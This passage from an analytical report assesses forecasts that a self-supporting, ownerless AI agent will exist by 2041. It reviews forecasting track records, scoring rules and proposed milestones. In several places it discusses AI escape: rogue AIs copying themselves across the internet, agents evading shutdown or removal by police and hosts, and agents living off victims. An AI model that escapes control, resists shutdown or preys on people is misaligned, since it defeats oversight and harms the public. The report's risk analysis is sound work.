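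Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period. Bayern replied that some statutes let the operating agreement override such rules, and that two companies might own each other. A bank would probably still ask which human was in charge. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would partly close the loophole by barring AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

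A company would make it easier for an agent to rent servers and get paid, but it would also give courts something to fine or dissolve. Qu and colleagues see this as the main reason to consider a limited form of personhood, in which an agent could be sued and would have to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that people could use full personhood to shift blame onto an agent, so they would keep those people liable as well. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) also treat personhood as a bundle of obligations, which society can confer for practical reasons without settling whether an AI is conscious. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm, so that they had more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. Any of these schemes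 would probably raise the chance that a law-abiding agent lasts a year.

### Slow adoption and one determined releaser

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, so companies will have commercial reasons to keep people in charge.

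This is a good reason to doubt that companies will soon hand over important work to ownerless agents, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one such agent will exist. A hospital that adopts AI has to satisfy regulators, insurers and staff, while an enthusiast with a server needs nobody's approval. One determined person is enough to start an independent agent, if the agent can then look after itself.

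A large population would be harder to sustain, because millions of agents would need millions of paying jobs, or millions of victims, and hosts willing to run them all. Slow adoption would limit the number that earn money honestly, since businesses would have to become comfortable hiring them. Even Ball predicts only that independent agents will exist, because he can imagine a future in which operating independently is unprofitable and such agents are scarce. Qu and colleagues reply that a few could still matter a great deal, as early computer viruses did, but that is a point about harm and gives no reason to expect more agents.

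### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about human conduct can change that conduct. Some forecasts are self-defeating, meaning that they make the predicted event less likely. Hayum's warning is meant to work this way. To persuade the United States to prepare, he describes a proliferation that nobody can shut down. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling and make the event more likely. If legislators believe Ball's claim that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, they may stop trying to prevent them, and an enthusiast may decide that releasing one makes no difference because somebody else will release one anyway.

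Suppose, with invented figures, that an independent agent has an 80% chance of appearing by 2041 under present policies and a 5% chance under strict worldwide controls. If strict controls have a 13% chance of being adopted, the overall forecast is 70%. If publishing this forecast alarms governments enough to raise the chance of controls to 50%, the correct forecast falls to about 43%.

A forecaster can allow for this reaction in advance. If a published forecast of *f* makes the chance of strict controls equal to *f*, the forecast that remains correct after everyone has read it satisfies

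*f* = 0.8(1 − *f*) + 0.05*f*,

which gives about 46%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a figure exists as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the reaction. Nobody knows how governments would react to a forecast about AI agents, so in practice the calculation is mostly guesswork.

A forecast is easier to make if the forecaster states which policy it assumes. "70% if present policies continue" requires an opinion about technology, while "70% after allowing for whatever governments do" also requires one about politics. Ball's "inevitable" is a third claim, which requires a probability near 100% under every policy that governments might realistically adopt. With the invented figures above, two people could agree that the probability is 80% without strict controls and 5% with them, but publish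 forecasts of 70% and 10% because one gives strict controls a 13% chance and the other gives them 93%.

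## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The record of earlier long-range forecasts can help readers judge how far to trust a fifteen-year forecast of independent AI agents. That evidence is thin, because very few of those forecasts came with a probability, a deadline at least ten years away and a clear rule for judging them. Some records also exist for AI forecasts covering one to five years, and they show errors in both directions.

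### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best long-range test comes from world politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Each group considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and gave the probability that each would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede. Forecasters counted as specialists if they said they had worked or written on the subject.

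The table gives the average Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | Share that happened | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
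|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods but still beat the base rate after 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than other educated people about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Events that nuclear specialists considered more than 50% likely failed to happen in 23% of cases, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

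The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so anyone who worried about those three did well. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that they asked easy questions about a placid period. But participants spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which led them to give 65% of the events a probability of zero. More careful work might have produced better scores.

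The participants also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. A person who gives an event a 20% chance in five years, and expects the yearly chance to stay the same, should give it 49% in 15 years and 67% in 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little.

In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear specialists put the chance within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one. The lowest forecast scores best for as long as an event doesn't happen, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if somebody had used a nuclear weapon in those ten years.

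### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for other records on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. He commissioned the analysis firm Bryce Space and Technology to check at least 400 forecasts of ten years or more from 17 government, industry and consultancy documents. He concluded that one can learn very little from such exercises.

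Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. For example, one from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but nobody can tell which machines would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it reached about 370). Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had collected the statistics needed to check them.

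Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Muehlhauser usually had no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether they were difficult. He found no sign that the people who ran or funded even the best-known exercises had ever checked the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

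### Two verdicts on famous futurists

In 2022 two reviews of well-known futurists reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* relied on work by Arb Research, which searched about a third of the non-fiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb extracted hundreds of predictions about technology, most of them for at least 30 years ahead, and graded each as right, wrong or ambiguous/near miss. It also rated how much each prediction differed from expectations at the time.

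The first column of figures below leaves out the ambiguous predictions and near misses, as Karnofsky does. The second counts them all as wrong.

| Writer | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right, counting unclear cases as wrong | Right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky considers this a respectable result for people who were guessing casually. Asimov, for example, correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he was wrong that cars would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground.

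Dan Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found much worse records. He put Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3% and Patrick Dixon's at 10%, and judged several others' predictions too vague to score. He put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, while Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%.

The reviews differ partly because they cover different people and partly because Luu grades more strictly. He counts near misses as misses and doesn't score a statement that something "may well" happen, since it can't turn out false. The second column of the table shows that how near misses are graded can explain only some of the gap. The choice of people and Luu's stricter reading of each sentence probably matter more.

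Karnofsky and Luu directly disagree only about Kurzweil's record. In 1999 Kurzweil made predictions for 2019, which volunteers later graded online. Karnofsky added up the votes for each grade, and about 12% of them were "true". Luu objects that volunteers chose which questions to answer, so the totals don't measure the share of predictions that came true. He averaged the grades for each prediction instead, and only 3 of 105 rounded to "true". Luu's method is better suited to measuring that share. Even by Karnofsky's count, grades of false or weakly false outnumbered grades of true or weakly true by almost three to one.

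Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that its forecasts of advanced AI deserved more trust because they involved far more work and stated probabilities. Luu replies that stating a probability doesn't make a forecast accurate when the subject is badly understood. The more accurate people he found, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail. But Luu picked them from memory because they had been right, so they are weak evidence about which habits lead to accuracy.

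None of these writers gave probabilities, so their hit rates can't be compared with a 70% forecast. A hit rate also depends on how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, which Caplan achieved mostly by betting against other people's bold claims.

Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy is relevant to anyone who extrapolates AI progress, because he exaggerated the existing trend and then assumed that it would accelerate. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would rise by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu found that it was rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

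### Old predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

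If people in every decade expect human-level AI in about fifteen to twenty-five years, we learn little from their predictions about when it will arrive. Such a date is soon enough to interest readers, but few will remember the prediction when it falls due. A forecast of independent agents within fifteen years is at the near end of that range, so readers have reason to ask what evidence supports it. The forecast could still be right, because people who keep making the same prediction may eventually make it at the right time. Some of the earlier predictions also can't be judged yet, since one made in 2010 would fall due between 2025 and 2035.

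Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. They had taken one column to show who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, for example by citing an expert's authority. After reclassifying the predictors, AI Impacts found that people working specifically on general AI expected it substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have had better information, or optimists may be more likely to work on general AI.

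AI Impacts suspects a further bias, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish their predictions than people who expect it in a century. It estimates that this bias makes published dates less than a decade earlier than survey answers. The finding that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead still holds after the criticism, but the data no longer support the claim that experts have no special knowledge.

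Surveys are often no easier to check than scattered statements, though they should be. In summer 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

The five-year forecast came due in 2023, and it is still unclear whether it was right. In June of that year, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate activities taking up 60% to 70% of employees' time, which would make the forecast too low. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a language model alone could help workers do about 15% of their tasks much faster, or around half with additional software, though speeding up a task isn't the same as automating it. More than two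 years after the deadline, tests on whole jobs still gave far lower figures. In October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects acceptably.

These sources measure different things and disagree even about the starting point. Before the survey, McKinsey had already put the share at about half, more than twice the respondents' estimate for 2018. The 60% forecast for 2028 will be just as hard to judge unless someone defines what it means to automate a task.

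### Too slow and too fast

Forecasts about AI benchmarks are easier to score, because an AI system either reaches a given level by a given date or doesn't. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included several such forecasts. Subject specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities for short-run and long-run events, then spent four months trying to persuade each other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

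In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the forecasts that had come due. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
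| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. A single underestimate of language models would produce all four misses, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence. The participants underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The Institute found no link between accuracy on the short-run questions and people's views of long-run risk, so the results don't show which side was right about AI's dangers.

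*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. This scenario, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superhuman systems by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI systems would solve 85% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, but the best actual score then was about 75%. The project found most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

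At 65% of the scenario's pace, events it places at the end of 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029. That error is modest compared with the decades that separate many forecasters' estimates, but the grading covers less than a year and only quantities the authors chose. The 65% figure may also be out of date. METR reported in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, discussed earlier, that capabilities there had grown almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

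The two records are compatible because the forecasters started from different expectations. Progress by 2025 was faster than most people in the tournament had thought likely in 2022, but slower than in an unusually aggressive scenario written in 2025. Someone who corrects for the tournament's underestimate by adopting the scenario's dates may therefore overcorrect.

### A scenario of 100,000 rogue AIs

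Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, comes much closer to the subject. In it, AI systems escape human control and copy themselves across the internet, and there are about 100,000 of them by November 2026.

No public evidence of any such population had appeared by that month. Nobody had documented an AI system that escaped, copied itself to other machines and went on supporting itself. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in never left OpenAI's computers, and programs such as Automaton had shown no lasting independence.

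A handful of rogue AIs could conceivably exist without anyone noticing, but a hundred thousand would be much harder to miss. If each cost a dollar an hour to run, together they would use about $876 million worth of computing a year, which somebody would be paying for or losing to theft.

Ånestrand did not fail in the way that a person who said "90% by November 2026" would have, because a scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, usually to help readers think it through. Even if each detail is likely, the details are unlikely to all be right, so the author can expect to be wrong somewhere. *AI 2027* likewise depicted a year that its authors considered especially likely, though several of them put the median date later.

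Scoring the rogue population as a forecast would require the probability that Ånestrand gave it, which can't be determined from the scenario alone. If he had given it 5%, his Brier score would be only 0.0025, because the population did not appear. If he had given it 60%, his score would be 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

Still, the absence of the predicted population is some evidence about how easily rogue AIs spread. Suppose a population this large had a 50% chance of appearing by now under a theory in which they spread easily, and a 2% chance under a rival theory. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 34%. Someone who expected rogue AIs to spread in the 2030s has almost no reason to change that forecast, because if they arrive ten years later than the scenario predicted, a fifteen-year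 forecast can still be right.

### Applying these records to independent agents

The world-politics study is the only one here with both probabilities and a horizon beyond fifteen years. It is some evidence that people who understand a subject can forecast better than a simple base rate over that period. But nuclear specialists had decades of earlier weapons programmes to learn from, and a country needs years of visible preparation to acquire nuclear weapons. Self-sovereign agents have no such history, and one person with a server might start the first. In that respect, forecasting them is like answering the question about nuclear war, where a good record so far is little evidence of who is right.

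The futurists' records are mainly a reason to distrust confident statements that independent agents are inevitable, and exponential curves extended to 2041 without a stated chance that the trend won't hold. The records can't show how much to lower a 70% forecast, because nobody knows what probabilities the futurists had in mind.

The benchmark records are more relevant to the capability condition, and they allow a rough test of how much an error about the pace of progress matters. If a forecaster's constant hazard rate is right except that progress moves at 65% of the expected speed, fifteen years bring only as much change as the forecaster expected in just under ten. A 70% forecast should then have been 54%, and a 10% forecast 6.6%. If progress is instead faster than expected by the same ratio, the figures become 84% and 15%.

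An error of that size therefore can't explain the difference between the two camps' forecasts. Most of the gap between 70% and 10% must come from something other than the speed of AI progress, such as whether agents can support themselves financially, whether people release them and how well anyone can shut them down. There are almost no past forecasts on those questions to score. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* covers some of them, but it is a single scenario that extends about eighteen months ahead.

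## Judging a fifteen-year forecast before the date arrives

Nobody can check a forecast for October 2041 against the outcome until then. Readers can judge it sooner by examining the forecaster's record, looking for contradictions among the forecaster's numbers, or watching for earlier events that would be more likely if the forecast were right.

Calibration applies only to sets of forecasts, and even then it is a weak test. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats it as a minimal "sanity check" and gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated there. So is one with a crystal ball who correctly says 0% or 100% each day, but only the second forecaster's predictions help people decide whether to take an umbrella.

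### Scoring one forecast

A scoring rule grades a probability once people know the outcome. For a stated probability *p*, the Brier score described earlier is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
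|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

Both rules reward honesty. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* should expect a Brier score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A person who believes 40% but says 70% to sound bold therefore expects a score 0.09 worse than an honest answer would get.

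The rules differ most in how they treat certainty. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the paper on the 2018 conference survey described earlier, reports that 41 of 157 expert respondents gave at least one answer of 0% or 100% to the survey's calibration questions. Some of those questions had not resolved, so the researchers used these answers as a crude sign of poor calibration.

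The outcome in 2041 will also be evidence about which forecaster to believe more. If an independent agent has appeared by then, the evidence will favour the forecaster who said 70% over the sceptic who said 10% by 7 to 1, the ratio of their probabilities. If none has, it will favour the sceptic by 3 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome 90% and the other forecaster gave it 30%. A reader who had thought them equally likely to be right should then be about 88% confident in the 70% forecaster if an agent has appeared, or 75% confident in the sceptic if none has.

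Checking the forecasts before the fifteen years are up provides even less evidence. If both forecasters assume a constant hazard rate, the 70% forecaster gives a 67% chance that five years will pass without the event, and the sceptic gives 97%. Five years without the event therefore favour the sceptic by only about 1.4 to 1, and ten years by 2.1 to 1. If both instead expect the hazard rate to start at zero and rise linearly, the ratio after five years is about 1.1 to 1.

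### How long a record has to be

Suppose a forecaster has made *n* independent forecasts of 70%. The share that come true has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/*n*), and about 95% of the time it will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. To measure the rate to within ten percentage points, *n* must be about

0.21 × (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 81.

Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test* gives a similar figure of around 100 questions to tell skill from luck. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the original superforecasters, needed nine months to collect a long enough record. If each question takes fifteen years to resolve, a forecaster would have to make all 80 or so forecasts at about the same time and then wait for the results.

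A short record can also make forecasters who avoid commitment look better calibrated than they are. In *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), simulated forecasters who hedged looked well calibrated in small samples even when the researchers had added a lot of random noise to their probabilities.

AI forecasts are a particularly poor source of independent questions because their outcomes share causes. A better training method can raise scores in maths, programming and freelance work in the same year, and a fall in investment can slow them all. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) shows that any number of perfectly correlated events provides only one observation, and that *m* events in blocks of *b* perfectly correlated ones are worth *m*/*b* independent events. Eighty AI forecasts in such blocks of ten are therefore worth eight independent ones, and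 the margin of error grows from ten percentage points to about 32.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, notes that its statistics assume independent questions and might overstate confidence. It cites the variety of its topics as partial reassurance, but a record of only AI questions lacks that variety. Updating the same forecast every year doesn't add independent questions either, because all fifteen numbers depend on one outcome.

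### Early questions linked to the late one

Short-term questions give forecasters a track record sooner, but skill at them may not carry over to long-term ones. The 2022 existential-risk tournament showed no link between accuracy on early questions and views of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules do well when things change slowly, but they could not predict the first independent agent.

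The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but it will provide little evidence about agents that pay their own bills.

A question that resolves early is more useful if its answer should change the long-range forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which developments would trigger a change. They suggest that anyone planning for slow progress should reconsider if AI systems independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers mostly concern capability rather than income, release or survival.

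In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions of this kind that could bring opponents closer together. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discussed the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. One of the best questions the researchers found, and one directly relevant to independent agents, is whether METR or a similar group will find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The table shows each group's median answers.

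| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 23% | 0.1% |

Such a finding would favour the concerned group's view of AI capabilities by 25 to 1 and raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from the two groups by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

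One reason is that the groups expect the important changes at very different times. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Questions about 2030 can't settle much of that disagreement. Those questions, especially the one about self-replication, should be more useful for judging a forecast that ends in 2041.

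For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, it was a question about economic growth that resolves only in 2070, followed by whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds. Relying on colleagues in this way is reasonable if those colleagues are responding to new evidence, but a group whose members all wait for one another may react late.

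### Conditional trees

In the same period, the Institute developed a four-step method for finding informative early questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

1. The participant gives a probability for the final event.
2. They list events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, that are at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. They choose the best one and describe it in more detail.
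3. They give a new probability for the final event, assuming that the early one has happened. They then repeat the process for later dates, which produces a branching diagram.
4. Researchers turn the chosen events into questions with resolution criteria. Other forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how much they would update.

The researchers rank the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. If the forecaster's present probability is *p* and the answer would change it to *q*, the gain is

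*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is the average of the gains from a yes and a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. It equals the improvement the forecaster expects in their logarithmic score. An event that would transform the forecast but almost certainly won't happen therefore has a low value, as does a likely event that would hardly change it. Dividing this value by the value of knowing the final outcome gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

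The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight forecasters, all superforecasters or people with similar records, rated them and compared some with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The most informative question in the whole comparison would remove only 6.3% of the average rater's uncertainty. It resolves in 2050 and concerns an AI disaster with many deaths and an ineffectual response. A question about developers having to disable an AI that had, for example, spread itself or seized resources would remove 1.6%.

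The evidence for the method comes from few people, who spent at most a minute on each judgment. It also measures how much the raters expect to update, which may differ from how much they do update when the events happen. In August 2024, Metaculus opened a public series based on the study that will stay open until 2100.

### Checking a forecast against itself

Some mistakes in a forecast are visible immediately. An event can't be less likely by a later date than by an earlier one, and a forecast that allows for several policies must equal the average of the forecasts under each one, weighted by how likely each policy is.

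Skilled forecasters can give probabilities that contradict each other. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a survey that followed the 2022 tournament. It defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median probability was 3.8% by 2070, but 3% by 2100 when a separate question asked about the same growth without mentioning AI. The AI specialists' medians were 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, some must have given the later date a lower probability, which is contradictory, because a median can't fall unless someone's own estimate does.

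The form of the question also affected the answers. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed with a statement that it would arrive within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

A reader can test the 70% forecast by asking the forecaster for probabilities at earlier dates. Suppose the forecaster says 10% by October 2036 and 70% by October 2041. These numbers are consistent, but they imply that if no agent has appeared by October 2036, there is a 67% chance of one in the next five years. The forecaster should be able to explain why those years are so different from the earlier ones. Passing such tests doesn't make a forecast accurate, since the forecaster who says 70% by 2041 and the one who says 10% can both pass them all.

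### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group, so their forecasts can be scored before the outcome is known. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this with 1,284 online participants. In early June 2021 the participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups, each with five prizes of $100. One group competed to be closest to the truth, another competed to be closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third entered a lottery that ignored accuracy.

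The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. More negative figures mean greater accuracy.

| Prize for | Error in central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the truth | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate in their central forecasts as those rewarded for matching the truth, and slightly less accurate across the range. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the questions were about familiar quantities and resolved within four weeks, so the experiment can't show whether the panel's opinion is a good substitute for the truth about 2041.

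Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail. Participants may expect the other group to be biased, have information that group lacks, make little effort, or collude with a friend in that group. Large teams reduce the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Anonymity makes collusion harder, and prizes for good written reasoning discourage laziness.

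Expected bias is the most serious of these problems for forecasts about independent agents. Suppose an expert believes 70% but expects the panel's median to be 10%. If the expert cares equally about being right and matching the panel, the model in *Reciprocal Scoring* implies they will answer 40%. If they care only about the prize, they will answer 10%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a panel with a strong record to be biased. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress, so an expert could reasonably expect them to do so again. That tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which might have discouraged some dissenters from stating their full disagreement.

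Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend such methods as a supplement to ordinary scoring. They acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead, but think even those gains would be very valuable.

### Bets and fifteen years of interest

A bet makes a forecaster pay for being wrong, but only if someone will take the other side. The price of a fifteen-year bet also understates the buyer's probability, because the money could earn interest in the meantime. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in October 2041 if an independent agent has appeared, and a buyer thinks the chance is 70%. At an illustrative interest rate of 4%, money grows by a factor of 1.8 in fifteen years, so the buyer should pay at most 70/1.8, or about $39, which could be misread as a 39% probability.

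The sceptic is worse off. To sell a ticket, they have to deposit enough to cover the $100 payout, and many markets pay no interest on deposits. If they sell at $39, they lock up $61 of their own money for fifteen years and expect to receive $90 on average, a return of 2.6% a year, when they could earn 4% risk-free elsewhere. They would sell only above $50, but the buyer won't pay more than $39, so the two can't agree on a price even though their probabilities differ by 60 percentage points.

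Paying interest on all deposits would solve this problem, since any price between $10 and $70 would then attract both. But a market with a 3% yearly chance of closing down would still have only a 63% chance of lasting fifteen years. Traders may also expect money to be worth less to them in a world full of independent agents, which would lower the price they are willing to pay.

Traders forgo little interest when a market closes within a year, so markets are better suited to the early questions. Markets on the effects of a policy need particular care. Karger and colleagues use the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one during a severe outbreak. Similarly, a market might show a higher chance of independent agents under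 strict controls simply because governments would adopt those controls after an alarming escape.

### Milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035

The milestones below are illustrative. They concern income and survival because the two camps probably disagree more about these than about capability.

| Deadline | Milestone | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | In an audited trial, an agent starts with $1,000, finds its own customers and covers all its costs for 90 days without human help | Income |
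| 31 December 2030 | An agent that nobody funds or instructs pays its way for 90 days and resumes on a new host after the old one closes its account | Income and persistence |
| 31 December 2035 | Such an agent is still running 90 days after police or several hosting companies announced an attempt to remove it | Survival against opposition |

Suppose forecasters agree that the 2030 milestone has a 60% chance of happening if an independent agent will meet the full criteria by October 2041, and a 10% chance if none will. Bayes' rule then says

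new odds = old odds × (0.6/0.1)

if the milestone happens. If it doesn't, the multiplier is 0.4/0.9. The 70% forecaster starts with odds of 7 to 3, and a hit raises them to 14 to 1, or 93%.

| Forecaster | Chance of the milestone | Forecast after a hit | Forecast after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 93% | 51% |
| 10% | 15% | 40% | 4.7% |

Either result should change both forecasts a lot, but the forecasters would still be about 50 percentage points apart. By the measure used in the conditional trees study, learning the result would remove about a fifth of each person's uncertainty. That is three times as much as the best question in that study removed, so the invented likelihoods may overstate how informative the milestone is.

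If no 90-day agent has appeared by the end of 2030, no independent one-year agent has either, so forecasters who lower their numbers for the first absence shouldn't lower them again for the second. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, the years without a one-year agent would alone reduce a 70% forecast only to 58%, so the absence of a 90-day agent is more informative.

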